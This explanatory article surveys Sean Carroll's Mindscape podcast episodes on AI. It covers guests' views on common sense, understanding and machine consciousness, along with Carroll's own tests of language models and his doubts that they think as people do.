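# Sean Carroll's Mindscape podcast on AI and AI risk

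## What is Mindscape, and how much of it is about AI?

Mindscape is a weekly podcast in which the physicist and philosopher Sean Carroll talks at length with scientists, scholars and writers about their work. Carroll started it in 2018, and it covers a wide range of subjects. Between November 2023 and February 2024, guests discussed menswear, cities on the Moon, the origin of the chemical elements and Margaret Mead's part in the history of psychedelic drugs, according to the directory *Explore every episode of the podcast Sean Carroll's Mindscape*. Artificial intelligence (AI) is one of Carroll's recurring subjects.

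Carroll is a bestselling author and a theoretical physicist at Johns Hopkins University, where he teaches both physics and philosophy. In a conversation with the physicist Brian Greene for the World Science Festival, he defended the Many Worlds theory of quantum mechanics, including its claim that the other worlds really exist, and the two also discussed whether an AI could ever be conscious. Carroll is a physicalist, meaning that he thinks everything, minds included, is physical, and he concludes that a computer could in principle duplicate consciousness and human reasoning. His doubts about today's AI are therefore about particular programs rather than about whether a machine could ever think.

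Carroll does not claim to be an AI researcher. In the solo episode *AI Thinks Different*, Carroll (2023) told listeners that he had never written a language model, did only trivial coding, and used these programs without doing research on them. He spoke about AI anyway because he thinks generalists should. In his view, everyone is entitled to opinions on physics, AI or religion, as long as they hold them only as firmly as their knowledge allows and stay ready to change them. He also complained that many of the people leading the public debate on AI know a great deal about computers but rather less about what intelligence, thinking and value are. That complaint partly explains why his guests include philosophers and people who study the mind as well as computer scientists.

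### How the show works

A new episode of Mindscape comes out every Monday. Over the 40 Mondays from 23 February to 23 November 2026, the podcast released 31 numbered episodes and nine "Ask Me Anything" episodes (AMAs) without missing a week. Most numbered episodes are interviews that last between an hour and a little over an hour and a half. Carroll occasionally speaks alone in a numbered episode, as he did three times in those months, each time on physics. He closes each year with a short Holiday Message, which in 2023 was about immortality.

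The AMAs are much longer, often three to four hours. Supporters on the crowdfunding site Patreon pay for them and send in the questions, and Carroll picks the ones he thinks he has something interesting to say about. Supporters also get the show without advertisements. Anyone can make a one-off donation through PayPal, which buys no privileges, and companies can pay to advertise. The transcripts are free on Carroll's website.

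Episode 375, with Karen Lutfey Spencer on dying and how to prepare for it, appeared on 23 November 2026. Of the 31 numbered episodes from 345 to 375, only one has language models in its title, *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans are Cognitive Cousins* (number 363, August 2026), and no other title contains "artificial intelligence" or "AI". From February 2026 until that episode, none was plainly about AI. Titles are a crude measure, because conversations about other subjects, such as those on animal minds and free will in the same months, can turn to machines.

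### The ideas behind the AI episodes

Most of the recent AI episodes concern large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind ChatGPT. An LLM is a neural network, a large mathematical function built from simple units that pass numbers to one another. Its basic task is to predict the next word. Given "she poured the tea into the", the network assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, high for "cup" and very low for "theorem". (In practice, it often predicts fragments of words instead of whole words.) To write a reply, the program picks a likely word, adds it to the text and predicts again.

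The network learns those probabilities from examples. In Carroll's account, the "fake neurons" start by firing more or less at random and mostly produce nonsense. Training then strengthens the connections that led to right answers and weakens those that led to wrong ones. When the network trains on text, nobody has to supply the right answer, because it is the next word. A standard penalty for a prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the actual next word. Using natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, so confident mistakes get much larger penalties. Developers then train the network further so that it answers people usefully instead of merely continuing their sentences.

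The science writer Anil Ananthaswamy went through the machinery with Carroll in Mindscape's *Anil Ananthaswamy on the Mathematics of Neural Nets and AI* (2025). Three of the topics they covered are worth having in mind:

- Backpropagation is the method that tells the program which connections to change. It works backwards from the penalty, layer by layer, and calculates how much a small change in each connection would have raised or lowered it. The program then nudges every connection in the direction that lowers the penalty.
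- The transformer is the network design that most LLMs use. It lets the network weigh all the earlier words in a passage when it predicts the next one, so that a pronoun can draw on a name from several sentences back.
- The curse of dimensionality is a problem for anything that learns from data. Split one measurement into ten ranges and there are ten boxes to fill with examples; do the same with six measurements and there are a million. Pictures and texts have far more than six, so almost every box stays empty and the program has to generalise from very little.

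LLMs belong to the connectionist tradition in AI, in which a network learns from data. In the older symbolic tradition, people wrote the rules by hand. A symbolic program might contain the statements "every bird has feathers" and "a penguin is a bird", and would derive from them that penguins have feathers. A person can read such a program and see why it reached its answer, but someone has to think of all the rules, and covering everyday life takes an enormous number of them. A connectionist program doesn't need handwritten rules, but what it learns is stored in millions or billions of numbers, so a reader can't find a line that states the fact about penguins.

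Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with the breadth of human intelligence. Carroll defines it slightly more narrowly, as AI that is "human-like in capacities and tendencies". He might therefore not count a machine that can do everything a person can do but lacks a person's tendencies, while someone who defines AGI by performance alone would. This difference may explain some of his disagreement with people who expect AGI soon.

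Value alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. It is hard because people are bad at spelling out what they want, and a machine that follows a badly worded goal to the letter can do damage without malfunctioning. An existential risk, as Carroll uses the term, is a threat to the existence of humanity. Some philosophers also count disasters that humanity would survive but civilisation would never recover from.

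### From common sense to language models

Mindscape took up AI early. Carroll recorded the thirtieth episode, *Derek Leben on Ethics for Robots and Artificial Intelligences* (2019), in January 2019. *Melanie Mitchell on Artificial Intelligence and the Challenge of Common Sense* (2019) followed that October. Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University and the Santa Fe Institute, had just written a guide to AI for general readers. At the time, programs could beat anyone at chess or Go but had trouble driving a car or holding a conversation. In his introduction, Carroll attributed this to a lack of common sense, which is basic to people and among the hardest things to teach a computer.

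The next guest was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In April 2020, in Mindscape's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, he discussed machines whose purposes might conflict with ours. Mindscape (2020) described human-level AI as still "a ways away" in the episode description, and the discussion was about preparing for it. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued, in Mindscape's *Gary Marcus on Artificial Intelligence and Common Sense*, that the features that make neural networks powerful also keep them from forming a robust common-sense picture of the world. He wanted to combine neural networks with symbolic methods.

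After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, one item on the 2019 list of failures no longer applied. In Mindscape's *Yejin Choi on AI and Common Sense*, published in August 2023, Carroll took it as given that LLMs could hold remarkably human-like conversations. He now wanted to know whether they understood the world or were just good at stringing words together convincingly. Choi, a computer scientist then at the University of Washington, studies both where such programs are intelligent and where, as Mindscape puts it, they are "still shockingly stupid".

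The subject changed less than the dates might suggest. Mitchell, Marcus and Choi all came on to discuss common sense, and all three episodes have it in their titles. But the evidence changed. Before ChatGPT, a guest could point to things that computers plainly could not do. Afterwards, programs gave good answers to a great many questions, and the argument moved to whether good answers were enough to show understanding. That is harder to settle, because both sides can accept the same transcript of a conversation and disagree about what produced it.

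The philosopher and cognitive scientist Raphaël Millière came on Mindscape in 2023 to discuss how artificial intelligence thinks, according to the show's archive. Later that year, in November, Carroll gave his own answer in *AI Thinks Different*, which he recorded just after OpenAI's board had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then taken him back. He mentioned that a listener named Johan Falk had asked in a recent AMA why experts judge the risks of AI so differently. Two computer scientists came on in 2024. In *Leslie Valiant on Learning and Educability in Computers and People*, Valiant identified the ability to learn new things as the crucial human trait. In *François Chollet on Deep Learning and the Meaning of Intelligence*, Chollet denied that LLMs would ever be intelligent in the usual sense, though he allowed that other kinds of AI might be. In January 2026, Carroll asked the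 philosopher Ned Block whether a computer program could be conscious at all.

The main AI episodes, in order:

| No. | Date | Guest | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | January 2019 | Derek Leben | What ethics should robots follow? |
| 68 | October 2019 | Melanie Mitchell | Why is common sense so hard for computers? |
| 94 | April 2020 | Stuart Russell | How can machines learn what people want? |
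| 184 | 2022 | Gary Marcus | Can neural networks acquire common sense? |
| 230 | 2023 | Raphaël Millière | How does AI think? |
| 248 | August 2023 | Yejin Choi | Do LLMs understand the world they talk about? |
| 258 | November 2023 | None (solo) | Do LLMs think as people do? |
| 272 | 2024 | Leslie Valiant | How do computers and people learn? |
| 280 | June 2024 | François Chollet | Is an LLM intelligent? |
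| 301 | 2025 | Tina Eliassi-Rad | What do AI and networks do to shared knowledge? |
| 336 | November 2025 | Anil Ananthaswamy | What mathematics makes neural networks work? |
| 339 | January 2026 | Ned Block | Could a computer program be conscious? |
| 343 | February 2026 | Tom Griffiths | Can mathematics describe thinking? |
| 363 | August 2026 | Chandra Sripada | How alike are LLMs and human minds? |

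These fourteen episodes make up less than 4 per cent of the 375, and most are in the later part of the run. Four are among the first 229 episodes, about one in 57. The other ten are among the 146 from Millière's onward, about one in 15, and three of those came within eight episodes in the winter of 2025–26.

Which episodes count as being about AI is partly a matter of taste. The episodes with Judea Pearl on cause and effect and Andy Clark on the predictive mind dealt with ideas that matter to AI but were not about AI itself. Ricard Solé's episode of January 2024 covered AI alongside octopuses, ant colonies and alien civilisations as possible ways of thinking. Although the physicist Max Tegmark wrote a well-known book on the future of AI and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, his episode, number 75, was mainly about the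 nature of reality, simulations and the multiverse. Counting all four would still leave AI episodes under 5 per cent of the total.

Most of the episodes in the table are about what kind of mind, if any, a machine has. Russell's is the only interview in the table that clearly focuses on the danger of advanced AI, and it predates ChatGPT. Carroll has said more about danger when speaking for himself, often because a listener raised it.

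Listeners ask about AI more often than you would expect from the episode titles. At least ten of the questions for Mindscape's *AMA February 2026* (2026) concerned AI or the Block interview, and eight of those ten followed up on Block. Other questions covered neutron stars, American politics and rodeo. One listener asked whether an image generator that had seen everything Van Gogh saw, except his own work, could have painted his pictures. Another disagreed with Carroll about AI safety, arguing that a machine can do harm without malice, just as a runaway road roller flattens whatever is in front of it.

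## What have guests said about whether machines understand or are conscious?

On Mindscape in 2019, Melanie Mitchell gave an example of skill without understanding from Breakout, the Atari game in which a player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Google DeepMind trained a program to play it using only the pixels on the screen, and the program reached a superhuman level. When another group moved the paddle up two pixels, the program could no longer play at all. Mitchell said it had never learned that there was such a thing as a paddle. It had learned to respond to certain patterns of pixels, and moving the paddle changed those patterns.

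Mitchell said the program lacked common sense, meaning everything people know without having to think about it. A self-driving car, for example, may lack a human driver's knowledge that a snowman at the roadside isn't going to cross the street. Mitchell suspected that evolution has built some of this knowledge into the human brain, and that programmers might have to build some of it into AI. Many deep-learning researchers regarded building it in as cheating, since they wanted their systems to learn everything from data.

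Carroll agreed with Mitchell. He had once suggested to the AI researcher Lex Fridman that a program for recognising the digit 3 might do better if it understood the number three, and Fridman thought this was a terrible idea. Carroll now said that perhaps we should teach computers "metaphysics", by which he meant that there are objects and that some things cause others. Computers could then work out the physics for themselves. He was also unimpressed by their victories at chess and Go, which he thought were the sort of thing computers ought to be good at, and would have been more impressed by soccer.

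Carroll once argued the other side, asking Mitchell whether a network might be forced to come up with concepts if developers made explaining its answers one of its goals. Mitchell found the idea interesting but thought it would be hard to do.

### Gary Marcus and the case for symbols

When Gary Marcus came on Mindscape in February 2022, he criticised OpenAI's GPT-3, a fluent language model. He had given it a story to finish, in which you are thirsty and don't have enough grape juice, so you find some cranberry juice, sniff it and pour it in. GPT-3 continued that you drink it and then die. Marcus said this was because "die" tends to follow words like these in the text GPT-3 had learned from, and that the model knew nothing about juice or poison. It also answered yes both when he asked whether it was a computer and when he asked whether it was a person.

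His more technical example was the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. If you train a simple network on binary numbers that all end in 0, it learns to turn 0110 into 0110 and 1010 into 1010. If you then give it 0011, a person would answer 0011, but the network answers 0010. The network has a separate output for each digit and trains each one independently, so the last output, which was always 0 in training, is 0 again.

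Carroll pointed out that the network hadn't really made anything up, since "the last digit is always 0" fits the training examples just as well as "copy the number". He asked why one rule is right and the other wrong. Marcus was delighted, and said that in thirty years nobody had asked him that. Many rules fit any set of examples, so a learner has to favour some kinds of rule over others. In Marcus's experiments in the 1990s, seven-month-old babies picked out abstract patterns and applied them to new cases. The network's mistake is also systematic, but it comes from favouring a different kind of rule.

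Symbols deal with this easily. For example, the equation *y* = *x* + 2 works for every *x*, including values nobody has tried. Marcus's model for combining symbols with neural networks was children, who add "-ed" to a new verb by rule and learn exceptions such as "went" one at a time. He also argued that some of deep learning's famous successes were already hybrids. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, combined neural networks with a traditional search through possible moves.

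The record of purely symbolic AI was not encouraging. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project had spent decades writing common sense as logical statements, such as that every person has a mother. Marcus thought it had shown something valuable, because Cyc could work out what Juliet expects to happen when she takes the potion that fakes her death. But Lenat had to translate the story into logic first because Cyc couldn't work this out from Shakespeare's text, and Marcus admitted that this was a huge part of the problem.

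Carroll asked whether a network could instead "deep learn" its way to common sense. Marcus thought it could only if it started with some notion of space, time, causality and lasting objects. Without those, it would be stuck in "correlation soup". Carroll replied that even this list probably understated the difficulty. A robot told to put away everything in the living room might saw up the sofa unless it also knew what people value.

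### Which of these failures lasted?

Many of the guests' criticisms of AI have not held up. Mitchell had said that twenty minutes with Siri would never fool anyone into thinking it was a person. By 2026 Carroll had no doubt that LLMs passed the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in a written conversation. Current models finish the juice story sensibly, can copy an odd binary number after seeing a few even ones, and keep track of what they have said. Marcus had dismissed attempts to clean up GPT-3's toxic language as Band-Aids, which was too pessimistic, because later training made chatbots considerably less toxic. His complaint that language models make things up has held up better.

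The identity example isn't quite settled either. Marcus was talking about a network that has to generalise from a narrow set of examples, while an LLM's training data already includes many examples of people copying things. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell raised the same difficulty when Steven Strogatz reminded her of Breakout. She said the Atari program had learned one game, but LLMs are "trained on everything", so in a sense they don't have to transfer their skill to anything new. Outsiders also don't know what is in the training data, so they can't easily tell whether a problem is new to the model.

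François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, which involves coping with the unfamiliar. By that definition, a long list of skills is weak evidence of intelligence unless you know how much practice went into them.

Mitchell admitted to Quanta Magazine that she would never have dreamed training on human text and images could get this far. In 2019 she had said that no machine had the concepts to do science in any meaningful way. By the time of the Quanta interview, an AI had solved Paul Erdős's unit distance problem by connecting two parts of mathematics in a new way, the kind of connection Mitchell called creative. She still wanted to know how many wrong paths the model had tried and how it had recognised the right one.

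Mitchell also still considers AI an "alien" intelligence that reasons very differently from people, and she wants researchers to test it as carefully as psychologists test babies and animals. She gave the example of Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst worked out that Hans was reading people's faces, since the horse failed when it couldn't see the questioner or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Mitchell described a similar case in which an AI system kept answering questions about scientific diagrams correctly after the experimenters removed the diagrams, because it was getting the answers from something in the wording.

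Marcus has remained one of the best-known critics of LLMs, and still argues for hybrids.

### What goes on inside a language model?

Raphaël Millière, a philosopher then at Columbia University, was more willing to credit the models with some understanding. In Mindscape's *Raphaël Millière on How Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, he responded to the common objection that an LLM only predicts the next word. Evolution, he said, only "optimises" organisms for passing on their genes, but it would be odd to conclude that he wasn't really thinking as he spoke to Carroll. We can't infer what abilities a process will produce from what it selects for. Carroll agreed that a model could be intelligent in some sense even if it only predicts words.

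The analogy only shows that understanding is possible. Millière wanted to find out whether the models have any by looking at what happens inside them, which is the subject of a field called mechanistic interpretability. Researchers can train a second program to identify a sentence's grammatical structure from an LLM's internal numbers. This works, but the LLM might contain that information without using it, so researchers also change the numbers and check whether the output changes. In very small models, they can sometimes work out by hand what individual parts compute.

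Given the sentence "man bites dog", the network first turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that doesn't yet carry any information about how the words relate. As the vectors pass through the network, components called attention modules add information from the other words. They can store different kinds of information in different parts of a vector, which keeps the fact that "man" is the subject separate from the meaning of "bites".

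Critics had long argued that neural networks couldn't represent this sort of structure, which symbolic programs represent with almost no extra work. Millière thought the evidence showed that LLMs develop a version of it during training. That weakens one of the main reasons for thinking hybrids are necessary, though it doesn't prove Marcus wrong about them. However, much of the evidence came from toy models, and a mechanism in a toy model may be only a small part of what a large model does.

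Millière also questioned the idea that a system trained on text can't know what words mean. The linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues had called language models "stochastic parrots", programs that string words together with no connection to the world. Millière replied that there are two parts to knowing a word:

- Referential competence is the ability to connect a word with the thing it stands for, for instance by pointing to a eucalyptus tree.
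- Inferential competence is the ability to connect a word with other words, for instance by defining "eucalyptus" or drawing conclusions about the tree's biology.

A scholar in New York might know everything in print about eucalyptus trees yet fail to recognise one in a forest. Someone who grew up among the trees might recognise them easily but know little of what has been written about them. LLMs are well placed to acquire the scholar's kind of knowledge, and perhaps a little of the other kind. Millière cited work by the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick, which found that the way language models arrange colour words internally partly matches the way the colours themselves are related.

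None of this surprised Carroll much. He said that people with experience of the world wrote the training text, so it would be strange if a model could infer nothing about the world from it. His doubts were about models' lack of a body. People get hungry and bored, and evolution has shaped them to survive, whereas ChatGPT doesn't get irritated if he opens it and asks nothing. Mitchell had made a similar point in 2019, when she said that human-like intelligence needs a body. But Carroll wondered whether it would be so hard to put a model in a robot and punish it for getting hurt.

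Millière answered that Google had already put language models into robots that could fetch things on request, but those models had learned from text beforehand rather than by acting in the world. He also saw no evidence that LLMs had goals of their own. They learn passively, and their internal settings stay fixed after training, so they can't adjust their aims in response to what happens to them.

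### David Chalmers and the hard problem

Researchers can test the abilities discussed so far, but consciousness is harder to test. In the December 2018 Mindscape episode *David Chalmers on Consciousness, the Hard Problem, and Living in a Simulation*, the philosopher explained the distinction he is famous for, between the "easy problems" of consciousness and the hard problem. The easy problems are about what minds do, such as recognising a face, solving an equation or reporting what is in the room. They may take a century or two to solve, but scientists know that a solution would identify the brain mechanism that produces the behaviour. The hard problem is why all this processing comes with subjective experience, such as what it is like to see red or feel pain, and doesn't just "go on in the dark".

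Chalmers thinks that current physics will never answer this. Physicists once tried to explain electromagnetism in terms of space, time and mass, and when that failed they accepted electric charge as a fundamental property with its own laws. He suggests that science may have to do the same with consciousness. This position, called property dualism, doesn't involve a soul or separate mental substance.

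Carroll, as a physicalist, disagreed. He also doubted whether it means anything to say that two people have the same experience of red. Chalmers answered with the example of colour-blind people who can't tell red from green. If their experiences of both colours matched his, then red and green would look the same to him, and they don't. So their experiences must differ from his in some way. Carroll accepted that experiences could differ, but still wanted to know in what sense they could be the same.

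The hard problem implies that behaviour can't settle whether a machine is conscious. Chalmers said that an AI claiming to be conscious would be very interesting, but probably wouldn't settle the question. He thought the answer mattered a lot, because if machines had experiences like ours, it would be "horrific" to treat them as we treat machines now. Property dualism doesn't rule out such machines, and Chalmers has long argued that a silicon system organised in the same way as a brain would have the same experiences.

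At the time, no machine was anywhere near passing the Turing test. LLMs have since made the problem practical, because they can describe feelings at length. Millière pointed out on Mindscape that research on human consciousness always ultimately relies on people's reports. An LLM's reports are poor evidence, because it was trained on a great deal of science fiction about conscious machines and readily imitates them. He thought this had happened with Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient after asking it leading questions.

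In a 2023 paper, *Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?*, Chalmers judged it somewhat unlikely that the models of the time were conscious, partly because they lacked unified agency and a "global workspace", a central store that makes information available to the whole system. But he thought later systems might well overcome these obstacles within a decade or so.

### Does consciousness need a living body?

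Functionalists would expect the right program to be conscious whatever it runs on. They define a mental state by the role it plays. Pain, for example, is the state that injury causes and that makes you pull your hand away, complain and be more careful next time. If a state in a computer played the same role, they would count it as pain too.

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist and former Mindscape guest, holds a view called biological naturalism, which ties consciousness to the processes that keep a living thing alive. Carroll brought it up near the end of his August 2026 Mindscape conversation with Chandra Sripada. He said that information might flow through an LLM and a brain in similar ways, but the brain also has a metabolism and much else going on besides the signals between neurons, which could "plausibly be really important for consciousness". He admitted that Seth's view was so close to his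 own that he had trouble telling them apart.

Sripada, who leans towards functionalism, said he was "flailing" on this question. He was drawn to the idea that the rhythmic electrical waves in mammalian brains might matter for consciousness, since LLMs have nothing like them. But engineers have also built artificial networks that compute with waves, which makes the waves look like just another way to store and pass on information. Much the same could be said about metabolism. If it matters because of what it does, a functionalist can say that a conscious machine would have to do that too. Seth's position is a real alternative to functionalism only if being alive matters in some way that no program could reproduce.

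Carroll's physicalism allows for a conscious computer but doesn't guarantee that one is possible, because consciousness might depend on metabolism, which is also physical. If Seth is right, a perfect simulation of a brain might not be conscious, although a machine with something like a metabolism perhaps could be. Sripada said that Carroll had once been attracted to functionalism and might have moved away from it, but Carroll didn't say whether he had.

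Carroll asked whether, given the uncertainty, people ought to be nice to LLMs. Sripada thought the possibility of harming them was worth taking seriously, and noted that some philosophers base moral status on reasoning or on having projects of one's own, rather than on feeling. Millière had worried that people might give rights to machines that feel nothing and end up harming humans for no reason, or deny rights to machines that do feel and treat them terribly. He thought it would be best not to build systems if we can't tell whether they feel.

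Carroll is fairly sure about present LLMs, though. In the August 2026 AMA of Mindscape, a listener, Kyle Stephens, asked about a paper by the AI company Anthropic, which had found a small set of internal patterns, the "J-space", that lets a model think about a concept without writing it down. The paper suggested that this might amount to a form of access consciousness, meaning that information is available for reasoning and report. Philosophers contrast this with phenomenal consciousness, the subjective experience that Chalmers's hard problem is about. Stephens asked whether Carroll thought LLMs had at least access consciousness.

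"No, I do not," he said. He hadn't read the paper in detail, but he thought the research was perfectly good. Researchers can find internal patterns that correspond to an LLM being "agitated" or "calm", and these patterns help predict its answers. He objected to the vocabulary. A little reluctantly, he compared using it to writing "I'm alive" on a piece of paper, photocopying it and concluding that the photocopier is alive. Nothing about how LLMs work, what their designers train them to do or how they behave made him think they were conscious.

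The photocopier comparison is a good answer to anyone who believes a chatbot has feelings because it says so. It works less well against access consciousness, which is defined by what a system does with information. A photocopier only reproduces the words "I'm alive," while the patterns Carroll described affect what the model goes on to say. That is the right kind of evidence for access consciousness, but it isn't enough on its own, and a functionalist would want to know how widely the model can use the information. Carroll allowed that someone might be able to make the case with more work. He also said that academics had done a bad job of defining consciousness clearly enough in advance to tell whether a computer had achieved it.

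## Does Carroll believe that language models think as people do?

In November 2023 Carroll was sure that language models don't think as people do. In August 2026 he said that the philosopher and cognitive scientist Chandra Sripada had made "a really good case" that in some important ways they do.

The earlier view comes from the solo episode *AI Thinks Different*. Carroll didn't dismiss LLMs in it. He had asked one for a syllabus for his course on philosophical naturalism, and although the first reading it suggested didn't exist, another was good enough to include. But he thought that talking to an LLM misleads people about what happens inside it. Everything else we have met that speaks fluently and knows a lot has been an intelligent agent, so we assume the LLM is one too.

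### Why Carroll thought LLMs were different

Carroll's main claim was that LLMs don't have a world model, or at least not one like a person's. Developers train LLMs to produce plausible text, not to represent the world. LLMs might still have developed a world model because that is the best way to produce such text. Carroll said that this would be "amazingly important and interesting", but he saw no evidence that it had happened. He didn't count good answers as evidence, because training rewards them however the LLM produces them.

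This is a reason to start out doubtful, but it can't settle the matter. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) argue that people who call LLMs "just next-token predictors" still have to show why a next-token predictor couldn't have real cognition. Carroll also used a rather high standard. He spoke of finding statements such as "gravity attracts" somewhere inside the program, but nobody expects to find such sentences written in a brain.

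He also argued that LLMs have no feelings or goals. He borrowed his notion of a feeling from the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, for whom feelings signal that something about an animal's internal state needs fixing. Hunger and pain work this way, and Carroll thought that boredom and anxiety do too. Animals evolved these signals because they aid survival. An LLM has no body to keep in balance. Carroll could turn off his computer and pick up the conversation a day later, and the delay wouldn't affect the program, whereas his students would get annoyed or worried if he stood silently in front of them. A chatbot that complained after ten minutes of silence would only have "fake motivation". He accepted that engineers could get closer to real motivation by letting robots compete and evolve, but they hadn't done it.

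That argument matters a lot if general intelligence must have human-like tendencies, as Carroll's definition says. It matters less to the question of how an LLM solves a problem, because something that never gets hungry could still work through a sentence the way people do.

Carroll concluded that the real discovery was how easy it is to sound human without thinking like a human. He offered two explanations. People may be fairly simple, so that a fairly short lookup table would cover most of what they say. Or they may be complicated but run on autopilot most of the time, using their full abilities only occasionally. He leaned towards the second, which would explain why it is hard, but possible, to find questions that reveal an LLM is not human.

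### The skillet, the prime numbers and the chessboard

Carroll went looking for such questions. They had to be new enough that an LLM couldn't rely on familiar combinations of words.

Carroll asked ChatGPT whether he would hurt himself if he picked up a cast-iron skillet with his bare hands, having used it the day before to bake a pizza at 500 degrees. ChatGPT's answer was yes, with a warning about severe burns. A pan cools overnight, so the answer should have been no. Carroll's explanation was that the other words in the question usually appear in text about burnt hands, and that they outweighed "yesterday". When some people told him they would have got it wrong too, he replied that a person may make the mistake out of laziness, but that this isn't why GPT made it.

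For the second test, he asked GPT-4, a more capable model, whether the product of two integers becomes more likely to be prime as the numbers grow. GPT-4 replied that the product is very unlikely to be prime and that the likelihood falls further for larger numbers. Carroll wanted it to say that the chance is always zero, since a product of two whole numbers has those numbers as factors. He admitted that he should have excluded 0 and 1, because 1 × 7 is prime.

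This slip matters more than he allowed. If you pick two whole numbers at random from 1 to 10, their product is prime only if one of them is 1 and the other is 2, 3, 5 or 7, which happens in 8 of the 100 possible pairs. From 1 to 100 it happens in 50 of 10,000 pairs, or 0.5 per cent. So the chance does fall as the range grows, and GPT-4's opening answer was right for the question Carroll had asked. GPT-4 then correctly stated that the product of two integers greater than 1 can't be prime, but its summary wrongly described such products as "almost always" composite, and more so as the integers get larger. That contradiction is better evidence for Carroll's view than the answer he objected to.

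A listener later asked GPT-4 a reworded question that specified integers greater than 1. This time it explained that the product can't be prime because it has extra divisors. But it still described the product as "less likely" to be prime, and it claimed that every such product has at least four divisors, which isn't true of 2 × 2.

In his favourite test, Carroll asked GPT-4 whether White or Black would generally win at chess on a torus, a board whose opposite edges join, so that a piece can leave at the top and come back at the bottom. On this board White's back row touches Black's, and the two kings start next to each other. White moves first, so Carroll's answer was that White wins immediately by taking Black's king with its own. GPT-4 talked about White's traditional first-move advantage, the need for new strategies and the lack of data on this variant. Carroll called this "highly sophisticated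 nonsense" and found the example completely convincing.

Some listeners disputed Carroll's own answer. One pointed out that White also starts in check, from the black queen, a bishop and a knight, and has no legal way out, so Black wins. Another said that both kings are in check, which the rules never allow, so the game can't be played. The second listener is right under the normal rules of chess, while Carroll's answer works if the players can capture kings. GPT-4 missed all of this, but Carroll had also overlooked the attack on White's king, in a question he called "very, very easy", and his oversight doesn't show that he can't picture a chessboard.

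All three tests have that weakness, because a wrong answer shows only that the model failed on that prompt. The cause might be the lack of a world model, a patchy world model, a misreading of the question or a habit of giving long, cautious essays. In Carroll's own Bayesian terms, the strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely the error is if there is no world model than if there is an imperfect one. If those chances are 90 per cent and 60 per cent, someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should become only 60 per cent confident that there is no world model. Several different failures would be stronger evidence, but only if they don't all have the same cause.

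Carroll said that none of this was definitive, and that this was why he was making a podcast instead of writing an academic paper. In another test, he reworded a well-known probability puzzle, which the model recognised in its usual wording but not in his. He called this only a "tiny, tiny amount of evidence". He also asked to hear from anyone who could tell him why he was wrong, especially if they all gave the same reason.

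### Could an LLM do original research?

Carroll doubted in 2023 that LLMs would become good at the insights needed for cutting-edge science "at any reasonable timescale", but added that perhaps they would. No LLM had produced a good scientific theory. He thought this was because they learn from what people have already said, so they answer a question about dark matter with existing ideas.

In mathematics, this forecast proved wrong in less than three years. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points, for example, can give five such pairs if they are the corners of two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that for large numbers of points, the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The model showed that it can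 grow faster than he thought, and it couldn't have been repeating the answer because nobody had written it down.

The result counts against Carroll's reason as well as his forecast, because mathematicians also learn from what others have written. In his partial defence, he was talking about programs that look for patterns in existing text, and he said that a different or hybrid approach might do better. Newer models also get a lot of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward successful attempts at a task, and can work through a problem at length before they answer. Solving a hard problem also doesn't show that a model thinks like a person, since it might have found the solution in some other way.

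When a worried computer scientist brought up the Erdős result in the August 2026 AMA, Carroll accepted that computers would take over some of mathematicians' work. He compared this to the arrival of quartz watches, which were cheaper and more accurate than mechanical ones but didn't put an end to them. Even if computers solved every problem, people would still want to understand the solutions. He said physics was safer for now, because a proof can show that a theorem follows from its axioms, but finding out what dark matter is takes experiments.

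Carroll uses Claude and ChatGPT, but mostly for small jobs. For a recent paper on a cyclic universe, he had an LLM plot the solutions to his equations, and he could easily check the plots. For his popular writing, he uses LLMs to find papers and ideas in fields he knows moderately well, but he says he would never paste their words into his own text. Most of his research is working out which equations to solve, and he finds LLMs "not any good at all" at that.

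### Sripada's case that LLMs are our cognitive cousins

Episode 363 came out a week after that AMA. Carroll asked Sripada, who teaches at the University of Michigan, whether LLMs had rediscovered the way people think or had found a different way to sound human, which would make them a kind of alien intelligence. Sripada preferred the first possibility and called LLMs "cognitive cousins". He had written a paper on the idea with his Michigan colleague Richard Lewis. A listener's comment on the Mindscape page identifies the paper as *Cognitive Convergence*, from July 2026.

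Carroll started with LLMs' mistakes, such as their famous failure to count the r's in "strawberry", which he had taken as very good evidence that they don't think as we do. Sripada answered that an LLM doesn't normally see letters. The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and the network receives each token as a single unit. Counting the letters in a token is a bit like counting the letters in a word you have only ever heard. This is a good explanation of the strawberry mistake, but it doesn't explain the skillet mistake.

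Carroll then gave a newer example. You are 500 feet from the car wash and want to get your car washed, so should you walk or drive? He said that LLMs tell you to walk, which would leave the car behind. Sripada admitted that he had been about to give the same answer. One guest's slip proves little, but it weakens the example, because Carroll had been arguing that LLMs make mistakes no human would make.

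Sripada thought that a tally of such cases would never decide the matter. He was more interested in odd effects that psychologists had documented in people long before LLMs existed, and which LLMs show too:

- Garden-path sentences lead the reader astray. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", people take "raced" as the main verb and get stuck at "fell". The sentence means that the horse that somebody raced past the barn fell.
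- In memory for lists, people do best with the first and last words and worst with those in the middle. Remembering one word also brings its neighbours to mind, especially the one that came after it.
- In visual search, a green L stands out at once among red Ls. Among red Ls and green Ts it doesn't, because no single feature identifies it, and people have to check the items one by one. Models that handle images as well as text also find the second task harder.

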